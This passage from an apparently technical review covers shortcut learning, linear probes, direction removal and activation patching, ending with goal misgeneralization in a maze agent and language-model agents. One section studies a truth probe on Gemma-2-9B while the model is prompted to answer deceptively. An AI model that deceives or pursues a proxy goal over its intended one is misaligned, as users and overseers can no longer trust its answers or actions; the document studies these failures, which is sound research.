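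In those experiments, most hidden neurons specialized in either the shortcut's bits or the intended feature's bits. Refitting the last layer worked mainly by lowering the weights on the shortcut neurons. For photographs, Qiu and colleagues could check for this specialization only indirectly. They refit the last layer once for each feature and found that few neurons had large weights both times.

### Memorized counterexamples

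A network trained on Waterbirds for 100 passes or more still mislabels many birds on the wrong background, even though counterexamples should keep pushing $b$ up until the classifier gets them right. A likely reason is that the network can memorize its training counterexamples and so get them right without relying on the intended feature.

To add this to the toy model, suppose the network has learned an accidental detail of each training counterexample, which adds $m$ to the score for the correct label. The error on counterexamples falls from $\sigma(a-b)$ to $\sigma(a-b-m)$. The table shows the push on each weight at $a=4$ and $b=1$.

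| Training data | Push on $b$ (intended) | Push on $a$ (shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% counterexamples | +0.054 | −0.041 |
| No counterexamples | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| 5% counterexamples, memorized with $m=8$ | +0.007 | +0.006 |

Once the network has memorized the counterexamples, they have almost no effect on training. The gap between the weights still closes, but about 140 times more slowly than before. A new bird on the wrong background doesn't share the accidental details, so its score is still $b-a=-3$ and the classifier gets it wrong. Sagawa and colleagues saw this pattern on Waterbirds, where their network fitted every training image but did badly on new images from its worst group.

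Preventing memorization doesn't solve the problem by itself. The strong weight penalty that kept the network from fitting every image made its worst-group accuracy even lower, perhaps because the penalty also tends to keep the weight on the bird small.

Memorization would explain why the number of examples matters. When every step uses new examples, as in the parity experiments, the network has nothing to memorize. The XOR network had more than 50,000 weights and only about 51 examples on which the easy feature was wrong, so it could easily have memorized them, though Hermann and Lampinen didn't test whether it did. Kirichenko and colleagues' results for networks trained from random weights fit the same explanation. On CelebA, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. On Waterbirds, which has less than a thirtieth as many training images, refitting raised it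 from 6.9% to only 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Birds are also harder to recognize than hair color, so dataset size is not the only difference.

A shortcut can dominate even without memorization, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They analyze a linear network trained with squared error on unlimited data that form clusters, with large clusters where the shortcut holds and small ones where it fails. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

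$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{V+\pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. With $V=0.1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With $V=0.001$, both weights are close to 1. Using a direction adds noise to the score of every example, and a small cluster contains too few examples to repay that cost. The result concerns how much the output depends on each direction, so it would hold even if a probe could read every feature perfectly.

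### Gradient starvation

The slowdown at $r=1$ is called gradient starvation. Once a network can classify an example confidently from one feature, its error on that example falls almost to zero, which leaves almost no signal for learning other features. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with points in a plane that form two curved classes. If the classes interlock slightly, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If one class is shifted just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, penalties on large weights and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

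Their formal definition compares trained networks. Let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the output responds to feature $j$ at the end of training, and $s_i$ the strength of feature $i$ in the data. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so that making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength in a two-class problem. They also propose a remedy, which is to replace the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. The network then can't become so confident that the error disappears. The remedy has limits, since Lim and colleagues prove that the shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary when training restrains the scores in this way.

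The theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which makes the mathematics manageable. Its hidden layers represent the same things after training as before, so the theorem can explain why the output ignores a feature but not why the feature becomes harder to decode from those layers. The suppression that Hermann and Lampinen measured, in which a feature was harder to decode from trained networks than from untrained ones, can't occur in this regime.

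### When the intended feature is the noisier one

A theory can explain changes in what a network represents only if it lets the encoder learn. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, do this with a two-layer linear network. In their model, the label is a linear function of the intended feature plus noise of standard deviation $\eta_c$. The shortcut is a copy of the label plus noise of standard deviation $\eta_s$ during training, but only noise in the test data. They assume squared error, unlimited data and infinitely small training steps.

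To minimize the training loss, the network should give the two features weights in the proportion $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, with

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

$\alpha$ is 0.9 if the shortcut is three times as noisy as the intended feature, and 0.1 if the reverse is true. Training pushes every activation toward the same mixture of the two features, which makes it hard for a new last layer to separate them. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the layer must multiply the activations by 10 to bring the intended feature to full strength, which also raises the shortcut from 0.9 to 9. If the mixture varied across activations, the layer could cancel the shortcut instead.

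Ye and colleagues prove that when $\eta_c<\eta_s$, the test error after refitting approaches at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the best possible error, or 1.11 times in the first example. When $\eta_c>\eta_s$, they prove a lower bound on this error that can reach $1+\eta_c^2/(2\eta_s^2)$ times the best possible error, or 5.5 times in the second example.

Experiments on real networks tested this by giving some training images the wrong label. On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images, so the theory suggests trouble once the bird doesn't match the label in more than 5%. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after refitting the last layer. The second row is for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds.

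| Labels that contradict the bird | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on Waterbirds | 95.0 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Pretrained encoder only | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

The lines cross between 4% and 6%, about where the theory predicts. The labels for refitting were equally noisy in both rows, so the decline in the first row must come from training's effect on the encoder. The decline is modest, though, and the bird is still easy to decode from the encoder even at 10%. On Dominoes with CIFAR photographs, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. The CelebA results fit the theory less well, because training still improved the encoder slightly when 10% of the labels contradicted the hair color, even though gender contradicted the labels in only about 6% of cases.

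The paper's remedy is to freeze some of the pretrained features before training the rest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with 10% noise was 92.4% when a quarter of the features were frozen.

The noise condition can't be the full explanation, because the XOR experiment satisfies it. The hard feature there was wrong 10% of the time and the easy one 20%, yet the network learned the easy one. The difference in how many layers the two features take to compute seems to have mattered most, but the theory leaves it out because no feature in a linear model takes more layers than another.

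### Which feature the network learns first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the shortcut to get ahead early in training. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the intended feature and the shortcut, meaning how quickly the network's output responds to each. At the first moment of training, every example pushes the response to the intended feature in the right direction, so it grows at the rate $\beta_c/2$. For the shortcut, counterexamples cancel part of the push from ordinary examples, which leaves $\beta_s(2r-1)/2$. The shortcut is therefore faster if

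$$\beta_s(2r-1)>\beta_c.$$

At $r=0.95$, the shortcut needs to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. In the toy classifier the two are equally strong, so if both weights started at zero, $b$ would lead from the start and the weights would never reach 4 and 1. When the shortcut is strong enough, the loss on counterexamples first rises above its starting value while the loss on the other examples falls. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the part of the score due to the background settled much faster than the part due to the bird.

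The proof again assumes a very wide network with nearly fixed weights. It also assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features and add their results, and that each feature is equally strong in every example. Because the intended feature has its own part of the network, the encoder cannot lose it under these assumptions. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length. It shows when the network learns the shortcut faster during that period, but whether the intended feature later catches up depends on how long the remaining errors last.

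A feature's strength in this sense depends partly on its size. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated inputs from two features and multiplied one of them by a constant to make it more available. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the intended feature, networks relied on it too much, even though it was right 85% of the time and the intended feature was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks did this more than shallow ones, and linear networks hardly did it at all. In a version with images, where the color of a circle and the color of a square each predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the color of whichever shape covered more pixels. A background usually covers more of a photograph than a bird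 does, so size could contribute to the background's head start in Waterbirds. These experiments measured which feature decided the output, and didn't test whether a probe could still read the other one.

Training settings can change the outcome on the same data. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks relied more on the intended feature when trained with larger steps. They attribute this to confident mistakes on counterexamples, which also produce the largest push on $b$ in the toy. The optimizer also matters. *Complexity Matters* used plain stochastic gradient descent on its parity data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares this on similar data with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. After training with Adam, a refitted last layer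 could recover the intended feature significantly better, and the shortcut less well, than after stochastic gradient descent. Adam made no difference in the gradient starvation example, where a single coordinate separated the training classes completely and so left no counterexamples to learn from.

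## Testing whether decoded information affects the output

A probe can succeed partly by memorizing its training examples, and it can read a feature that the network doesn't use. Control tasks with random labels estimate how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers either remove the direction that the probe reads or replace the activations with those from another input, then check whether the output changes.

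Researchers developed many of these methods on language models, and the latest studies apply them to models that answer questions about texts or pictures. These models can also take shortcuts. For example, a model asked how many legs an animal in a picture has may give the usual number for that species instead of the number shown.

### Control tasks with random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorize by giving it a second task that the network could not have learned. For a probe that reads a word's part of speech from a language model, the procedure has three steps.

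1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "dog" happens to get "adverb", it keeps that tag wherever it occurs.
2. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
3. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract the second accuracy from the first. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points, so it could have reached its accuracy on the real tags largely by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on the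 real ones almost unchanged. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too flexible, or just that the activations identify words well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights instead of a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task optimally. The table returns each word's tag from the training set, or the most common tag if the word is new. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. It seems safer to use selectivity only for comparing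 probes on the same activations. Like a comparison with an untrained network, selectivity can't show whether the trained network uses the feature.

### Removing the decoded direction

If a linear probe has weights $w$, it responds only to the part of the activations $h$ that lies along $w$. Subtracting that part gives

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and the probe's response $w\cdot h'$ is then zero for every input. In the toy classifier with the score $4s+1c$, removing the direction for the intended feature $c$ leaves $4s$, which changes the score but never the label.

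Removing a probe's directions once is rarely enough, because other directions often carry similar information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal in BERT, the language model from the DFR experiments. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed its directions, fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As controls, they removed the same number of random directions and, separately, gave the network the true value of the property as an extra input to check whether its accuracy recovered.

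Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common class | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
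| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could decode phrase boundaries from BERT well above chance, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt the predictions. In this test, however, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The same network can evidently make slight use of a feature in one task without using it in another.

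The large effects in the table are less reliable. Removing information about the 45 parts of speech took out 585 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove even more directions. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy to 14.6%, but removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so this result was no evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

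Two methods that remove fewer directions did provide such evidence. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could read about the property. Accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, compared with 93.9% and 94.0% when the same number of random directions was removed. BERT therefore does use part of speech, but removing it lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points relative to these controls, not by the 80 points that the older method suggested.

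When a network uses a shortcut, the data used to find the direction matter as much as the method. A probe for the bird fitted to the Waterbirds training images will partly detect the background, so removing its direction also removes some of the shortcut. Fitting the probe to group-balanced images, like those used in DFR, avoids this. Removing a direction can also leave behind information that no linear probe can detect.

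### Activation interchange

Removing the decoded information can produce activations that the network would never compute from a real input. Activation interchange, also called activation patching, instead replaces activations with ones the network computed from a real input.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the feature of interest and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the network on both and store the activations.
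3. Run it on one of them again, and at a chosen layer and position overwrite the activations with those from the other input.
4. Let the remaining layers compute from there, and measure how far the output moves toward the output for the other input.

If the output changes, the replaced activations carry information that affects it. Repeating the procedure at each layer shows which layers carry such information.

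Huang and Chang applied interchange to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate vector of activations for each patch. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and then a step that processes each position separately. The network's answer comes from an extra vector called the CLS token, which belongs to no patch. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count black squares and rectangles, which it did without error. They then made pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one erased, and exchanged activations between the images in each pair. Separately, they fitted linear probes to read the total count.

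| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does interchange change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, early layers | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or erases an object |
| Object patches, middle layers | Imprecisely | Yes, even for an object present in both images |
| Object patches, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Well | Yes |

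In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied a square's activations from a two-object image into the run on an image whose only object was a square in the same place, and the answer unexpectedly changed from 1 to 2. The square's activations must have carried information about the rest of the image that the probe could hardly decode. They did not carry an exact count, because copying one object's activations from a three-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The dataset had only 1,000 images and the probes were linear, so a better probe might have decoded more.

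Huang and Chang tentatively explain why some activations that a probe can read have no effect on the output. In the final layers, attention no longer moves the count from the patches to the CLS token. In the last layer this is by design, since only the CLS token feeds the answer. In the middle layers, attention still writes to the CLS token, so it restores the original count from the patches after the interchange replaces it. An interchange without effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the network may hold the same information in several places, and replacing one copy leaves the others intact.

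### Splitting a truth probe into features

Replacing a whole activation vector shows that something in it affects the output, but not which feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a single probe direction. The probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model. The prompts instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

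To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the activations as an approximate sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are 16,384 fixed directions, called features, and the strengths $f_i$ are mostly zero for any one input. The probe's response is then approximately

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in $f_i$ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though that is more than the 2 or 3 expected by chance.

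They then subtracted chosen features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout.

The 27% figure comes from a larger set of features than the 13% figure, so comparisons at a fixed set size are more informative. The table gives averages over five runs.

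| What the researchers removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's response | 17.6 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features that line up best with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The second row weakens the contrast between what the probe reads and what the model uses. A feature can line up well with the probe but hardly ever be active, so removing it does almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how much they contribute to the probe's response, without using any information about the model's output, removing them had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The probe therefore did read features that affect the answer, but its weights alone don't show how important those features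 are. The gap between features high on both lists and probe-only features also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

Removing the features did not make the model more truthful. In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times; 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. Even removing the whole probe direction left more than four fifths of the answers unchanged, so most answers did not depend on what the probe reads at this layer.

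### A picture of an animal with an extra leg

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, combined probes and interchange to study errors closely resembling a bird classifier's. They used pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one edited, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Other pairs changed the number of chess pieces or of elements in a flag or logo. They asked the same question about both pictures, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The number in the picture is the intended feature, and the usual number for that kind of object is the shortcut.

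The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, has an image encoder followed by a 36-layer language model. On 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, it answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

To see whether the model represented the true count, Zhou and colleagues fitted a probe with two hidden layers at every layer of the language model. The probes read the activations at the last token of the question, the position from which the model produces its answer. The researchers trained them on 19,753 ordinary photographs of one to nine objects from a different dataset, so the probes could not have memorized the edited pictures. They then applied the probes to cases where the model gave the usual count for an edited picture. They looked for a middle layer where the probe gave the true count a probability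 above 50%, followed by a lasting switch to the usual count in later layers. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs. They found such a layer in 49.8% of the failures of the 3B model and 62.5% of those of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

This test is easy to pass, since a count has to pass at only one of many layers and the probes' readings often fluctuated from layer to layer. It would be useful to compare how often an arbitrary wrong count passes the same test. In the other half of the 3B model's failures, the true count did not pass at any layer, so the model may not have represented the extra leg at all.

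The probes' training data also contain a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues kept only photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the true count always equaled the model's answer, and a probe could learn to read either one. In the last layers the probes increasingly favored the usual count, but they may have been reading the answer that the model was about to give. Their readings therefore don't show that the true count had disappeared from the activations.

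For the interchange, the researchers ran the 3B model on the ordinary picture and, at one layer, replaced the activations of the last token with those from the edited picture. They measured the change in the margin

$$t=\text{score of the edited count}-\text{score of the usual count},$$

which for the ostrich is the score of "3" minus the score of "2". The table gives the average over all 197 pairs.

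| Where they replaced the last token's activations | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| In layer 27, after the attention step | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

Almost all of the jump at layer 27 comes from attention. When the last token's activations are replaced before the attention step, attention still adds information from the ordinary picture's tokens, whereas activations replaced afterward already include the information that attention added from the edited picture. Much of the edit's influence on the answer therefore reaches the last token at layer 27. In the middle layers, the last token's activations resemble the CLS token in the counting network, because a probe can often decode the count from them but replacing them has little effect.

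But the influence is very small. Replacing the last token's activations after the last layer exactly reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the whole average effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the edited count against the usual one by $e^{0.301}\approx1.35$, and about three quarters of this effect is present by the end of layer 27. The experiment shows where the picture affects the output, but it can't show what would happen if the model relied on the count that the probe reads, because the replacement activations come from runs in which the model itself nearly always gives the wrong answer.

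In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the language model on pairs like these and left the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on the cases they analyzed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training resembles retraining a last layer on balanced data, and the gain suggests that the encoder's output often contained the count. But the training pictures came from the same collection, so the model may have memorized some answers.

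Blurring part of a picture can also reveal a failure to use visual information. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region that a question asks about and studied 83 examples where this hardly changed one model's output. Linear probes on the image encoders of six models could tell the blurred pictures from the clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of more than 65 points. However, the gap would be 50 points even if the encoders had not registered the blur, because a useless probe would score 50% and the answers would never change. Detecting blur also doesn't show that an encoder represents the answer, which may rightly stay the same if the object is still recognizable.

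### Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

A similar problem affects the most striking figures in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). Basu, Patel and colleagues tested language models on 400 medical messages, 144 of which physicians had judged to describe a hazard that required action. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a random hazardous message scores higher than a random harmless one. The model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call this 53-point difference a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

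The two percentages measure different things. AUROC depends only on how well the scores rank the messages, while the share of hazards detected also depends on how readily the model flags a message. A model that ranked all 400 messages perfectly but flagged only the top 65 would have an AUROC of 100% and detect 45% of the hazards. The whole gap could therefore arise without any difference in information.

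Accuracy on the same messages gives a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of them. The model was right on 281 of 400, or 70%, flagging 65 hazards and passing 216 harmless messages. Part of this 26-point gap arose because the program that checked the answers searched for phrases like "call your doctor" and missed advice worded differently. A better program raised the share of hazards counted as detected from 45.1% to 72.9%.

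The probe's 96% is also poor evidence that the model represents medical danger, because the probe already reached 95.5% at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient records. A probe that only distinguished physician-written messages from real ones would get 320 of the 400 right, or 80%, and individual words could account for much of the rest.

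Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the output by changing activations. Two methods pushed Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones. A third method set 20 features of a sparse autoencoder to their typical values for detected hazards. The fourth used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of labeled medical concepts that a user can adjust.

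| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, push at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The two pushes worked only at high strength. At a tenth of the strength, the push at layer 23 corrected five errors and caused five, and a random direction did about the same. Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling was no better than adjusting random ones. Adjusting the autoencoder features had no effect at all, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the change. But adjusting random features also had exactly zero effect, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

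These failures provide little evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The pushes followed the difference between detected and missed hazards, which was only moderately similar to the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages. The counts also leave out harmless messages, where a push toward raising the alarm could have caused false alarms.

Ding and Zhang (2026) provide a better-matched comparison in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They asked eight language models questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, such as an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The intended feature is the answer that follows from the premises, and the shortcut is what people normally believe. Ding and Zhang fitted linear probes only on questions where the two agree, then compared the probes with the models' own answers on the same 80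 questions where the two conflict. The probes were right on at least 96.9% of these questions for every model, while the models' "Yes" or "No" answers were right on 35% to 52.5%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the real ones.

On 30 pairs of commonsense questions that swap cause and effect, removing the identified direction eliminated 96% of the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the two versions. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model evidently uses the identified direction on ordinary questions, but this test did not include the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, changing the activations only along this direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

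Ding and Zhang had more success when they replaced the last token's complete activations at layer 27 with those from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the model has 28 layers, so replacing activations this late is close to copying the other question's answer.

They acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincided with the question format, so the probe may have partly picked up the format. A probe fitted to one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings. In a stricter set of questions, which separated direct causes from mere correlations, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B was always right, but so were the model's answers, so there was no gap between the two to explain.

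Changing the question gave stronger evidence that the models could work out the answers. On the items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing causes another. When asked to choose between two arrows, one from the first thing to the second and one in the opposite direction, it answered correctly 98.8% of the time. The choice may be easier, but this result doesn't depend on a probe, because the model itself produced the correct answers.

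## Goals that agents represent but do not always pursue

A bird classifier that relies on the background gives a single wrong label, but an agent takes many actions in a row, so one that has learned a shortcut can skillfully navigate to the wrong place. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it for an agent that is trained to maximize a reward $R$, the intended objective, and then placed in a changed environment. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of $R$ there because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward $R'$, the behavioral objective. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has a capability failure instead.

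The formal version compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. A mixture of policies that each pursue some reward gives the path probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and a mixture of policies with no such aim gives it probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Both probabilities depend only on behavior, so two agents that behave identically satisfy the definition equally well, even if one's network represents the intended goal in detail and the other's doesn't represent it at all.

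### The maze agent

The best-known example is a maze agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent kept going to the corner, following a shortcut instead of the intended feature, the cheese. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions found misplaced cheese more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

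In the game CoinRun, the agent runs to the right past obstacles and collects a coin at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. An agent trained without any such levels mostly ran past the coin, but it missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin still had some influence on its behavior.

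Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the maze agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the corner did not always earn the reward, so representing the cheese's location was useful during training. The findings may not carry over to an agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square.

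In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, the agent reached the cheese, its intended goal, about 71% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distances were the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the splitting point to the cheese. Straight-line distance from the splitting point helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of steps. An efficient planner would use only the number of steps, whereas this agent seems to respond to how close the cheese looks.

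### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive activations were at the cheese's location.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, they used activation interchange, overwriting the 11 channels with their activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the splitting point in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The move sometimes changed even with the cheese in the same place, so the channels also carry something besides its location. The 40% is harder to judge, because two cheese locations often require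 the same move. The natural ceiling is how often the most likely move changes when the cheese itself is moved.

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every square of a maze, they took the direct path of $n$ steps from the start to that square and computed

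$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent takes the right step at point $t$. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are figures per step. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a 20-step path without a wrong move is below one in a thousand, so the edits redirect the agent only partly. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer to. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

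### A goal that wins in some mazes

The agent uses the information in its cheese channels, since changing that information changes where it goes. In BERT, by contrast, a probe could read the phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt the word predictions. The intended feature also determines the agent's destination in most of the test mazes, whereas in the toy classifier with the score $4s+1c$ it affects the score but never the answer.

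A closer analogy is a score in which the weight on $c$ shrinks with distance, so that only nearby cheese outweighs the corner. The interchange examples fit this analogy. When Mini and colleagues imported a cheese location near the top right, the agent went there, but when they imported one far from the top right, it ignored the cheese.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the network as pursuing several goals depending on context, which suggests that something in each maze selects either the cheese or the corner. A single fixed rule that adds the attraction of the cheese to that of the corner would produce much the same behavior, and a regression on distances can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the agent pursues the cheese in some conditions, so it is a poor example of an agent that represents the intended goal and never acts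 on it.

### Language models on a grid

Unlike the maze agent, a language-model agent is told its goal in the prompt. If it fails, it may have misread the situation, or it may have represented it correctly and still acted badly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text drawing of a grid with walls, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

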